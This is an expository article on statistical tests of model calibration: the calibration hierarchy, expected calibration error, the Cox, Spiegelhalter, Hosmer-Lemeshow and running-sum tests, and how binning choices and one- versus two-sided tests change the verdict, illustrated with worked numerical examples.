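# Testing whether a model is calibrated: the null hypothesis, the burden of proof and statistical power

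## Calibration and the logic of a statistical test

A probabilistic prediction model assigns a probability to an event, such as rain tomorrow, a patient having a certain disease, or a language model's answer being correct. The model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance on a hundred different days. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about seventy of those days and the forecaster's other probabilities, such as 20% and 90%, also match how often it rains. Meteorologists began comparing forecast probabilities with observed frequencies in the early 1900s, and medicine, psychology and machine learning later took up the practice.

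A single forecast cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see a dry day three times in ten after forecasting a 70% chance of rain. Checking calibration therefore requires many forecasts, and in any finite set the observed frequency can differ from the true one by chance. Evaluators use statistical hypothesis tests to decide whether the gap between the forecast and observed frequencies is larger than chance would readily produce. Such a test starts by assuming that one claim is true, and its conclusion depends heavily on which claim that is.

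Write X for the information the model receives about a case, f(X) for the probability it outputs, and Y for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The model is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = z) = z, for every value z that the model outputs.

The left-hand side is the share of cases in which the event happened, among all cases in the population for which the model outputs z. As a function of z, this share is the calibration curve, c(z). For a calibrated model, the curve is the diagonal, c(z) = z. If a model is right on 84% of the answers to which it gives probability 0.9, its curve lies below the diagonal at 0.9, and the model is overconfident there.

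*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an early example of such a curve, in tabular form, from a 1920 paper by Hallenbeck. The table sorts 123 rain forecasts into groups ten percentage points wide. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20 and 29%, which is 23% and about right. It followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, which is 53%, so those forecasts look a little low.

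The average distance between the curve and the diagonal, E|c(f(X)) − f(X)|, is the expected calibration error (ECE). If a model outputs 0.9 on half its cases and 0.6 on the other half, and the event happens in 84% of the first half and 60% of the second, the distances are 0.06 and 0, so the ECE is 0.03. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead adds up the distances for both outcomes, the event and its absence, which doubles the ECE for a yes/no question. The test in that paper uses squared distances. Under any of these definitions, the ECE is a property of the model and the population, and nobody observes it directly. The usual estimate groups the outputs into bins and compares the average output in each bin with how often the event happened. This estimate comes out above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because it counts chance differences as error.

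### Calibrated and useless

Even an uninformative model can have an ECE of zero. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated, because there is only one value of z to check and it is right. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, call this constant predictor calibrated "but quite uninformative". They also prove that a model is calibrated if it outputs the true frequency of the event given any summary of the input, however crude. A given problem therefore typically has infinitely many calibrated models, from the constant predictor to the best possible one.

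The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between output and outcome, separates the two qualities. It splits exactly into two parts:

E(f(X) − Y)² = E(f(X) − c(f(X)))² + E(c(f(X)) − Y)².

The first part is the calibration loss. The second, the refinement loss, comes from giving the same number to cases that turn out differently. The constant forecaster has a calibration loss of 0 and a refinement loss of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A better-informed forecaster might say 50% on half the days and 10% on the rest, and be right about both groups. This forecaster's calibration loss is also 0, but the refinement loss is only 0.17. Suppose a third forecaster sorts the days in the same way but exaggerates, saying 60% and 0%. The calibration loss is 0.01 and the total loss is 0.18, still better than the constant forecaster's 0.21. Yet with enough data a test of calibration would fail the third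 forecaster and pass the first, because it doesn't measure refinement loss.

### Four levels of the claim

Researchers who build medical risk models have used the word "calibrated" for claims of different strength. In 2016, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues sorted these claims into four levels, each implying the ones below it (*A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*).

The lowest level is mean calibration, which requires the model's average predicted probability to equal the overall rate of the event. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model can meet this requirement even if its prediction for every person is wrong.

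Weak calibration asks for two numbers to be right, the calibration intercept and the calibration slope. Both come from the odds, p/(1 − p), on a logarithmic scale. The evaluator fits a line,

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the output,

and weak calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. A slope below 1 is the usual mark of an overfitted model, one whose outputs are too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for instance, an output of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) goes with true odds of only 3 to 1, a frequency of 0.75, and an output of 0.1 goes with a frequency of 0.25. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease, built on patients from 18 European and American centres, that showed an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its risks were too high overall and also too spread out. (For the intercept,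 the convention is to hold the slope at 1 and ask whether the outputs are too high or too low on average.)

Moderate calibration is the definition given at the start, c(z) = z at every output z, and "calibrated" without a qualifier means this level. A model can have a perfect calibration intercept and slope without meeting it. Suppose a model outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally often, and the event follows 30%, 30% and 90% of the time. The average output and the event rate are both 0.5. The errors are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1, which are symmetric around the middle output, so the best-fitting line has an intercept of exactly 0 and a slope of exactly 1. The model passes both lower levels, yet every number it outputs is wrong, and its ECE is 0.13. Ordinary modelling choices can also produce such patterns. In one of the simulations by Van Calster and colleagues, the true risk depended on the logarithm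 of a biomarker, but the model used the biomarker itself. On the 10,000 simulated patients used to fit it, the model had a perfect intercept and slope but a visibly bent calibration curve. The intercept and slope were perfect because the standard method of fitting a logistic regression forces them to be so on the data used for the fit.

Strong calibration, the top level, requires the output to equal the event rate for every combination of input values: P(Y = 1 | X = x) = f(x) for every x. A model can be calibrated without being strongly calibrated. Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to all its answers, half of them about arithmetic and half about geography, and is right on 98% of the arithmetic and 82% of the geography. The model is calibrated because 90% of its answers are right overall, but 0.9 is too low for arithmetic and too high for geography, so a user who asks only about geography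 always gets a misleading probability.

Strong calibration is the most desirable of the four levels, but it is nearly impossible to check. Van Calster and colleagues simulated patients with four predictors of three values each, which makes 81 combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations had only one patient, so their observed rate was 0 or 1. With 10,000 patients to build the model and another 10,000 to check it, the observed rates for the combinations still did not match the predicted ones. They matched only when each group had 10 million patients. Real models cover far more than 81 combinations. Evaluators can still compare a model's outputs with event rates in a few chosen subgroups, which tests somewhat more than the third level requires.

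There is also a positive argument for stopping at the third level, which is that it already protects decisions. Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose output is at least t, where t is the risk at which treating and not treating come out even. A measure known as net benefit counts +1 for each treated patient who has the disease and −t/(1 − t) for each who does not, so at t = 0.2 a needless treatment costs a quarter of what a needed one gains. If the model is calibrated, treating a patient with output z contributes on average

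z − (1 − z) × t/(1 − t) = (z − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive above the threshold and negative below it. Treating exactly the patients above t therefore does at least as well as treating everyone, and at least as well as treating no one. Van Calster and colleagues prove this guarantee in an appendix. It is a modest one. The constant predictor enjoys it too, since with a single output the rule collapses into treating everyone or no one, and a strongly calibrated model can do better. But it fails for miscalibrated models, sometimes at visible cost. The 2019 article cites a validation on 2 million British patients of two models for ten-year cardiovascular risk, which ranked patients about equally well. At the traditional threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated one, QRISK2-2011, would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and the NICE version of the Framingham model, which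 overestimated risk, 206.

### Several classes, and intervals

Many classifiers output probabilities for more than two classes, and for these the definition of calibration again has several versions. The strictest applies to the whole list of probabilities. It requires that among cases where the model outputs (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the three classes occur 70%, 10% and 20% of the time. A per-class version requires that among cases where a given class received 0.2, that class occurs 20% of the time. The version most common in machine learning applies only to the top prediction, and requires that among cases where the largest probability was 0.9, the favoured class is correct 90% of the time.

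*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) points out that the per-class and top-prediction versions are the yes/no definition with Y redefined as the event "the case belongs to class k" or "the model's first choice is correct", respectively. A test built for yes/no outcomes therefore applies directly to both.

Reducing full calibration to a weaker version can discard information that matters. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a car's image classifier that gives 0.9 to "no creature" and the remaining 0.1 either all to "person" or all to "animal". The two outputs are identical if only the top prediction counts, but a driver would want to know the difference. They also construct a three-class model that passes both the per-class and the top-prediction versions but fails the full one. It outputs the numbers 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in all six possible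 orders, equally often. When it outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the true frequencies are 0, 0.7 and 0.3. When it outputs (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), they are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Across these two outputs, the first class is always given 0.1 and occurs exactly 10% of the time. The errors cancel in the same way for every class and every value, and the top prediction, always at 0.6, is right 60% of the time.

Full calibration implies every partial form, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes, but the reverse does not hold. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) ranks top-prediction calibration below per-class calibration, and per-class below full. This is a fair ranking of difficulty, but per-class calibration does not imply top-prediction calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues give a counterexample with 40 cases in which every class is calibrated at every value,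 yet only 7 of the 20 predictions with a top probability of 0.4 are correct (35%).

The top-prediction version is weaker than the other two even when there are just two classes, although that survey and Vaicenavicius and colleagues also describe all three as equivalent in that case. Suppose a forecaster says "rain, 70%" on half the days and "dry, 70%" on the other half, and it rains on 80% of the first group and stays dry on 60% of the second. The favoured outcome occurs 70% of the time, so the top predictions are calibrated. But it rains 80% of the time when the forecast chance of rain is 70%, and 40% of the time when it is 30%. A test of a model's confidence in its own answers therefore checks only the weaker claim, and it can miss overconfidence in one kind of answer that is offset by underconfidence in another.

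Forecasts of a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature or a robot's position, usually come with an interval. Calibration then means coverage, so 95% of a model's 95% intervals should contain the outcome. This too is a yes/no question, because the outcome either falls inside the interval or does not. Valentin (2026) warns in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* that coverage is an average over all cases. A model's intervals may contain the outcome too rarely where it reports low uncertainty and too often where it reports high uncertainty, and still reach 95% overall. For a safety engineer, this is the worst way to fail, because the intervals are unreliable in the cases where the model reports low uncertainty.

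### Null hypothesis, p-value, size and power

It rained on 8 of the 15 days for which the 1920 forecaster gave roughly a 45% chance of rain. If the true chance was 45% each day and the days were independent, 8 or more rainy days would occur about 35% of the time. The gap of eight percentage points is therefore no reason to think the forecaster was miscalibrated. A hypothesis test turns this reasoning into a procedure with known error rates.

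A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data contradict it strongly enough. In most tests of calibration, this is the exact null, that the model is perfectly calibrated. Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2024), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, write it as E(Y | π = z) = z for any predicted risk z, where π is the model's output. When the outcome is 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability of a 1, so this is the same condition as before. The alternative hypothesis describes the departures from the null that the test should catch. It may be general ("some output is wrong") or specific. For example, the alternative in Lee and colleagues' test is that the calibration error is at least some amount ε, since no test can be expected to detect arbitrarily small errors.

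The evaluator then picks a test statistic, a number that tends to be larger the further the data are from what is expected under the null. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed if the null is true. Because its calculation assumes that the model is calibrated, the p-value cannot be the probability that the model is calibrated, although surveys repeatedly find that researchers and students misread it that way.

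The evaluator fixes a threshold before seeing the data, often 5% by convention, and rejects the null if the p-value is at or below it. Rejecting a true null is a type I error, and the highest probability of this error under the null is the size of the test. Failing to reject a false null is a type II error. Power is the probability of avoiding a type II error by rejecting the null when a stated alternative is true. A test has a single size, but its power depends on the alternative, so a power of 80% is meaningful only if the alternative is also given, such as a true frequency of 0.8.

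The standard procedure combines two conflicting schools of thought, as *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) recounts. For Ronald Fisher, the p-value measured the strength of evidence against the null in the case at hand. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule of behaviour with a threshold chosen in advance and a guaranteed error rate over many uses, and they made no claim about any single use. An auditor who must pass or fail a model is closer to Neyman and Pearson, while a researcher who asks how well the data fit the claim of calibration is closer to Fisher and can report only the p-value.

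Valentin firmly favors a pass-or-fail verdict over a score. A person still has to decide whether a score such as an estimated ECE is good enough, and the requirements for putting a system into service call for a pass or a fail with a controlled rate of false rejection. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) take nearly the opposite view, that a test should never be the sole input to a decision and that an estimate with its uncertainty is more useful than a yes-or-no result.

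### Eighty-four right out of a hundred

A model answers 100 questions, gives each answer a 0.9 probability of being right, and gets 84 right. Because the model gives every answer the same probability, the first and third levels of the hierarchy coincide, and the claim under test is that the true frequency of right answers is 0.9.

If it is, and if the answers are independent, the number of right answers follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k right is

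C(100, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(100 − k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are the right ones. The expected number is 90 and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3, so 84 lies two standard deviations below expectation. Adding up the chances for 84, 83, 82 and so on down to 0 gives about 0.04.

The choice of alternative hypothesis can change the result of the test, even with the same data and the same 5% threshold. If the evaluator set out to detect overconfidence, only low counts of right answers are evidence against calibration, so the p-value is 0.04 and the evaluator rejects calibration. If the evaluator set out to detect miscalibration in either direction, high counts would also be evidence against it. The usual two-sided p-value doubles the smaller tail, to about 0.08, and the evaluator does not reject calibration.

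The one-sided test rejects at 84 or fewer. The two-sided test, with at most 2.5% in each tail, rejects at 83 or fewer and at 96 or more. Because counts are whole numbers, each test's chance of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis is below 5%. The chances of rejection are as follows.

| True frequency of right answers | One-sided test (overconfidence) | Two-sided test (any error) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (calibrated) | 0.040 | 0.044 |
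| 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 0.97 (underconfident) | practically 0 | 0.82 |

The first row gives the sizes of the two tests and the other rows give their powers. The two-sided test has less power against overconfidence, by ten percentage points at a true frequency of 0.85, but it can also detect a model that is right far more often than its outputs indicate. The one-sided test also has a wider null hypothesis, that the true frequency is 0.9 or higher. Its size is the rejection rate at exactly 0.9, the point in that range where a false rejection is most likely.

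The right test depends on what the evaluator needs to know. Greenland and colleagues reject the common advice to always use two-sided p-values, arguing that the test should be one-sided when the practical question has a direction. Valentin argues that the question has a direction in safety work, because intervals that are too narrow expose a robot near a cliff edge to risks its planner has not allowed for, while intervals that are too wide only make it move too cautiously. This argument is persuasive for the robot but less so where underconfidence also harms people, as when a medical model understates a high risk and patients go untreated.

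An evaluator cannot choose the one-sided test after seeing that the result, 84, suggests overconfidence. Someone who always tests in the direction the data lean has two chances to reject a calibrated model, so the true size of a "5%" test is 10% with a continuous statistic and 6.4% with these counts.

The test also depends on the answers being independent. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind it at once, including unstated ones. Suppose the 100 questions came in ten blocks of ten near-duplicates, and the model tended to get a whole block right or wrong together. In the extreme case, where it always did so, the standard deviation is about 9.5 answers instead of 3, and a shortfall of six would be unremarkable. A p-value of 0.04 may therefore mean that the model is overconfident, or that the evaluator treated near-duplicate questions as independent.

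Suppose the evaluator chose the two-sided test in advance, found p = 0.08, and did not reject. This result does not show that the model is calibrated, because with the same data the test would not reject any true frequency between about 0.75 and 0.91 (the 95% confidence interval). The best-fitting frequency is 0.84, and even 0.77 has a larger p-value than 0.9, the value being tested. With only ten questions, neither test would reject calibration if the model got seven right.

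People often mistake "not rejected" for "shown to be true", and how often they do so depends partly on how the results are reported. Lytsy and colleagues cite studies of Australian university students by Fidler, in which 39% took a non-significant test result to mean that there was no effect, compared with 13% when the results were given as confidence intervals. This lends some support to Greenland's side of the argument, since readers can see how uncertain an estimate from 100 answers is more easily from "between 0.75 and 0.91" than from "p = 0.08, not significant".

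Lee and colleagues write that failing to reject the null hypothesis means only that there is no statistically significant evidence of miscalibration. They add that one may still use the classifier as if it were calibrated until such evidence appears. The data do not compel that policy, because an evaluator who had started from the null hypothesis that the model is right 80% of the time would also have failed to reject it with the same 84 answers.

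## Tests of exact calibration

The binomial test of the 84 right answers was possible because the model gave every answer the same probability. Most models output many different values, often only once each, so an evaluator has to combine evidence across outputs. Every test of the exact null for yes/no outcomes works with the errors Y − f(X), one for each case. If the model is calibrated, an error at output p has mean zero and variance p(1 − p). The tests combine the errors in different ways, and each can miss errors that cancel when combined.

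### Cox's test of intercept and slope

In 1958 the statistician David Cox proposed testing probabilities by regression. The evaluator fits the line that defines weak calibration, with intercept a and slope b, and asks whether it explains the outcomes much better than the line with a = 0 and b = 1. The test statistic is the likelihood ratio,

LR = 2 × [log-likelihood at the fitted a and b − log-likelihood at a = 0, b = 1].

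Under the null hypothesis, LR approximately follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of two squared independent standard normal variables. The test rejects the null at the 5% level when LR exceeds 5.99.

Suppose a model outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 a hundred times each, and the event follows 28, 50 and 72 times. The model is overconfident at 0.2 and 0.8. The fitted line has intercept a = 0 and slope b = 0.68. The likelihood-ratio statistic (LR) is 7.3 and the p-value is 0.03, so the test rejects calibration.

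Now suppose the event occurs 30, 30 and 90 times, the pattern that satisfied weak calibration earlier with an ECE of 0.13. The best-fitting line has exactly a = 0 and b = 1, so LR is 0 and the p-value is 1. Collecting more data would not help Cox's test detect this miscalibration, because it checks only weak calibration.

This test is the best choice when miscalibration follows a straight line in the log-odds. Sadatsafavi and Petkau treated it as the gold standard in simulations of that kind, and it had the highest power of the four tests they compared. Its power could be low when they made the relationship nonlinear.

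### Spiegelhalter's test

David Spiegelhalter, another statistician, turned the Brier score into a test in 1986. For a single case with output p,

(Y − p)² = p(1 − p) + (Y − p)(1 − 2p),

which is easy to check by putting in Y = 0 and Y = 1. The last term averages zero if the model is calibrated, so the expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p), which the evaluator can compute from the outputs alone. The test compares the actual score with this expectation:

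Z = Σ(Y − p)(1 − 2p) / √[Σ(1 − 2p)² p(1 − p)].

Under the null, Z is approximately standard normal. A large positive Z means the Brier score is worse than the model's outputs imply, as happens with overconfidence. With 28, 50 and 72 events, Z is 2.83 and the p-value is 0.005. This is smaller than Cox's p-value because the test concentrates all its power on this one kind of error.

The weight 1 − 2p is positive below 0.5, negative above it and zero at 0.5. Errors at 0.5 therefore don't affect Z, and errors in the same direction above and below 0.5 can cancel. If a model outputs 0.3 and 0.7 equally often and the event happens 20% and 60% of the time, every output is ten percentage points too high, yet Z averages zero. Z is also exactly zero for the pattern of 30, 30 and 90. Spiegelhalter's test checks whether one weighted average of the errors is zero, and this condition doesn't correspond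 to any of the four levels of calibration.

### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

The most common test in medicine sorts the cases by output, divides them into g bins, usually ten bins of equal size, and compares the observed number of events in each bin with the expected number. Writing n for the number of cases in a bin, o for the observed events and e for the sum of the outputs, the statistic is

C = Σ [(o − e)²/e + (o − e)²/(n − e)],

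with the sum running over the bins. The first term compares events and the second compares non-events. The following table works through an invented data set in which each bin contains a single output value.

| Output | Cases | Expected events | Observed events | Contribution to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 16 | 4.00 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 14 | 2.25 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 24 | 1.71 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 46 | 1.50 |
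| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 56 | 1.44 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 54 | 1.50 |

In the first row, for instance, 6²/10 + 6²/90 = 4.00. The total is 12.40.

Under the null, each bin's term is roughly the square of a standard normal variable, so on fresh data C approximately follows a chi-square distribution with g degrees of freedom. With six bins, the 5% threshold is 12.59 and the p-value is 0.054, so the test narrowly fails to reject the null.

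The distribution differs on the data used to fit the model, because fitting has already moved the outputs closer to the outcomes. For a fitted logistic regression, Hosmer and Lemeshow found by simulation that g − 2 degrees of freedom is a good approximation. With four degrees of freedom, the same 12.40 would have a p-value of 0.015. An evaluator who uses g − 2 on fresh data with ten bins will reject a calibrated model about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

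With the right distribution, the test keeps close to its stated size in large samples. Henzi, Puke and Dimitriadis (2023), in *A Safe Hosmer-Lemeshow Test*, applied it to calibrated predictions in 1,000 simulated data sets at each of four sample sizes, from 1,024 to 8,192 cases. It rejected calibration between 4.5% and 6.2% of the time. The approximation is rougher in small samples. The 100 answers, 84 of them right, form a single bin with C = 4.0 and a p-value of 0.046, whereas the exact two-sided binomial test gave 0.08.

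Unlike Cox's and Spiegelhalter's tests, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test can detect a bent calibration curve:

| Events after outputs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | Cox | Spiegelhalter | Hosmer-Lemeshow, three bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 50, 72 (overconfident) | p = 0.03 | p = 0.005 | p = 0.05 |
| 30, 30, 90 (bent) | p = 1 | p = 1 | p = 0.000003 |

The Hosmer-Lemeshow test still misses errors that cannot show up in a calibration curve. *A Comparison of Goodness-of-Fit Tests for the Logistic Regression Model* (Hosmer, Hosmer and colleagues, 1997) simulated a risk that depended on a continuous variable x and on membership of one of two equally common groups. At the top of the range of x, the risk was 20% in one group and 90% in the other. A model that knows only x should output about 55% there, which is badly wrong for every individual but right on average. With 500 cases, the test rejected this model only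 6.8% of the time, hardly more often than it would reject a correct one. The paper counts this as low power, which is fair if the test is meant to check whether a regression includes the right variables. But a test of calibration should not reject this model, because a model can be calibrated without being strongly calibrated.

### How regrouping changes the verdict

The evaluator chooses the bins, and that choice can change the p-value substantially. The 600 outcomes in the six-row table give a p-value of 0.054 when each row is its own bin. If the evaluator merges the rows in pairs, 0.1 with 0.2, 0.3 with 0.4, and 0.5 with 0.6, the expected counts are 30, 70 and 110. The observed counts match them exactly, so C is 0 and the p-value is 1. If the evaluator instead merges only 0.2 with 0.3 and 0.4 with 0.5, the merged bins have 38 events against an expected 50, and 102 against an expected 90.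 C is then 12.25 with four degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.016.

This also happens with real data and standard software. Hosmer and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 189 births at a hospital in Springfield, Massachusetts, to predict low birth weight from the mother's age, weight, race and smoking. Six statistical packages produced identical coefficients, but their Hosmer-Lemeshow tests, all with ten groups, gave p-values of 0.020, 0.065, 0.109, 0.127, 0.147 and 0.159. The packages differed only in how they chose the boundaries between groups, but a researcher testing at the 5% level would have rejected the model only with the package that gave 0.020.

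Henzi and colleagues found a wider spread of p-values for predictions of credit card default in Taiwan. They adjusted the outputs of a logistic regression to improve its calibration, then tested the adjusted outputs on 6,000 customers with 80 different binnings, which gave p-values from 0.00 to 0.91. With 12 bins of equal numbers of customers, the p-value was 0.15 if outputs on a boundary went into the lower bin and 0.91 if they went into the upper bin. With 12 bins of equal width, it was 0.02.

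Some of this spread comes from a poor binning rule rather than from the test. Of the 80 p-values, 24 are below 0.05, and 16 of these come from a single rule that places defaulting customers first among those with tied outputs. Under this rule the bins depend partly on the outcomes, so the chi-square distribution no longer applies. Without the rule, the p-values still range from 0.00 to 0.91. The unadjusted logistic regression, by contrast, failed under all 80 binnings. Regrouping is therefore most dangerous for models whose miscalibration is slight or doubtful, which are also the models for which an evaluator most needs a test. An evaluator who uses this test should choose the bins, including how to treat ties, before seeing the outcomes.

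### Running sums of errors

An evaluator can avoid bins altogether by sorting the cases from the lowest output to the highest and adding up the errors along the way. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, plot the running sum

C_k = (1/n) × Σ(Y_j − p_j), summed over the k lowest outputs,

against k/n. The slope of this graph over any stretch is the average error there. The graph is level, apart from noise, where the model is calibrated, and it falls where the outputs are too high.

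The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the graph's largest distance from zero. The Kuiper statistic is the graph's highest point minus its lowest, which equals the largest absolute total error over any unbroken range of outputs. The evaluator divides either statistic by the standard deviation of the final sum, √[Σp(1 − p)]/n. Under the null, the scaled graph behaves like Brownian motion, the continuous random path that a sum of many small independent steps approaches. The scaled Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic then averages 1.25 and has a 5% threshold of 2.24. The scaled Kuiper statistic averages 1.60 and has a 5% threshold of 2.50.

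For the bent pattern of 30, 30 and 90 events, the unscaled sum of errors rises to +10 after the outputs of 0.2, falls to −10 after the outputs of 0.5, and returns to zero. Its standard deviation is 7.5, so its largest distance from zero is 1.32 standard deviations (p = 0.37) and its range is 2.65 (p = 0.03). These p-values are upper limits, because the sum may reach more extreme values within a group, depending on how the evaluator orders the tied cases. The Kuiper test, which uses the range, rejects calibration, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest distance, may not.

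Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend these statistics partly because they have no settings to adjust, so "fudging their results is simply impossible". That is true of each statistic on its own, but an evaluator could still run both tests and report only the more convenient result.

With enough data, both statistics can detect any departure from calibration, whereas the Hosmer-Lemeshow test with fixed bins can miss some no matter how much data there is. With limited data, both have little power to detect errors that change sign from one output to the next. In the six-row table, the running sum of errors is never more than 6 from zero, or 0.55 after scaling, which is less than half the average for a calibrated model.

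Sadatsafavi and Petkau's bridge test splits the running sum into two parts. The evaluator proceeds as follows.

1. Compute the total variance T = Σp(1 − p), and plot the running sum divided by √T, which gives a path S. Space the cases along the horizontal axis in proportion to p(1 − p), so that the axis runs from 0 to 1.
2. Take the end point of the path, which is approximately standard normal under the null. It measures only whether the outputs are right on average, and a normal test gives a p-value, p_A, for mean calibration.
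3. Subtract the straight line from the start of the path to its end. Under the null, what remains behaves like a Brownian bridge, a random path that starts and ends at zero, and is independent of the end point. Its largest distance from zero follows the Kolmogorov distribution, which gives a second p-value, p_B.
4. Combine the two by Fisher's method: compare −2 ln p_A − 2 ln p_B with a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom.

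Together the two parts test calibration in the full sense. Sadatsafavi and Petkau tried the method on models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. They built one model on 17,796 patients from outside the United States and another on only 500 of them, then tested both on 23,034 American patients. The two models ranked patients almost equally well. The large-sample model passed (p = 0.27). The small-sample model's average prediction was nearly correct (p_A = 0.49), but p_B and the combined p-value were both below 0.001, so it failed. The graph shows that this model overestimated risk by 8.6 percentage points on average for patients with a predicted risk above 23%, and underestimated it by 0.4 points for everyone else.

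Sadatsafavi and Petkau also compared the power of four tests in simulations with 100, 250 and 1,000 cases: Cox's test, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test with ten groups, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the running sum, and the bridge test. When the errors were linear in the log-odds, the bridge test had the second-highest power, after Cox's test, in almost every setting. When the errors were nonlinear, it had more power than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test in almost every setting. The exceptions in both sets were models with the right shape but the wrong average, for which the second half of the bridge test has nothing to detect.

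The comparison left out the Kuiper statistic, which can do better when the average is right. For the pattern of 30, 30 and 90, p_A is 1 and p_B is at most 0.06, so Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of up to 0.23, compared with 0.03 for Kuiper. All these tests need enough data for the Brownian approximation to hold. Sadatsafavi and Petkau suggest a total variance T of at least 30, which takes 120 cases if every output is 0.5 and 333 if every output is 0.9.

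### Forecasts of a whole distribution

A forecaster of tomorrow's temperature may give a full probability distribution instead of a single probability. The usual test converts each outcome into its percentile within its own forecast. If F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and Y the outcome, the converted value is

U = F(Y),

the probability integral transform. An outcome at the forecast's 30th percentile has U = 0.3. For a calibrated forecaster, 10% of outcomes fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution, so the values of U are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

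The evaluator can look at a histogram of U. A U-shape means that too many outcomes fall in the tails, so the forecasts are overconfident. A hump in the middle means they are underconfident, and a slope means they are too high or too low on average. For a formal test, the evaluator can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between any value u and the share of values at or below it. If the outcomes are independent, the 5% threshold is about √[ln(40)/(2N)] for N forecasts. Valentin gives 0.136 for 100 forecasts and 0.071 for a year of daily ones.

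This test pools all the forecasts, so it misses errors that offset each other between kinds of case. Suppose 75% of summer temperatures are above the forecast median and only 25% of winter temperatures are. If the values of U in the two seasons have mirror-image densities, 2u and 2(1 − u), the pooled values are uniform. The forecaster then passes however much data there is, despite being wrong in both seasons. Valentin addresses one version of this problem by grouping the forecasts by their stated uncertainty and testing each group separately.

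For safety work, Valentin also proposes a one-sided test on the folded value |2U − 1|, which measures how far the outcome is from the middle of the forecast. This test rejects only if outcomes fall outside the forecaster's intervals too often. Valentin calls it "effectively blind to bias" in the forecast mean, but that holds only for small biases. If every forecast is too low by 0.3 standard deviations, the folded curve shifts by only 0.02, well within the threshold of 0.064 for 365 forecasts. The unfolded curve shifts by 0.12 and usually fails. If every forecast is too low by one standard deviation, the 95% intervals contain only 83% of the outcomes, and the folded test easily detects the bias.

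### Why an estimated ECE needs a threshold

Machine learning papers usually report an estimated ECE instead of a test result. The estimate is hard to interpret by itself because it is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. The size of this bias follows from the binomial distribution.

Take a bin of n_bin cases, all with output p, from a calibrated model. The observed frequency differs from p by an amount that is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n_bin). The ECE uses the absolute value of this difference. For a standard normal variable with density φ, the average absolute value is

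2 × ∫ z φ(z) dz (from 0 to ∞) = 2φ(0) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80,

so the bin contributes on average

√(2/π) × √(p(1 − p)/n_bin).

| Cases per bin | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.126 | 0.116 | 0.076 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.008 |

If a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with outputs close to 0.9, its estimated ECE will average about 0.024 with ten bins of 100 answers each and 0.070 with a hundred bins of ten. Adding data does not remove this bias if the evaluator adds bins in proportion. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that the estimate never falls below a "noise floor" if the number of cases per bin stays bounded while the bins narrow.

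An evaluator cannot simply subtract the bias, because the bias depends on the unknown true error. It is largest for calibrated models and almost disappears for clearly miscalibrated ones. For example, if a model outputs 0.9 and is right 84% of the time, a bin of 100 cases gives an average absolute difference of about 0.061, very close to the true 0.06.

Binning can also bias the estimate downward, because errors within a bin can cancel. Merging the rows of the six-row table in pairs, for example, reduced the estimated ECE from 0.06 to 0. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that with fixed bins and unlimited data, the estimate settles at or below the true value. Narrow bins therefore inflate the estimate, while wide ones can hide real errors. The T-Cal test manages this trade-off by choosing the number of bins to suit the errors it aims to detect.

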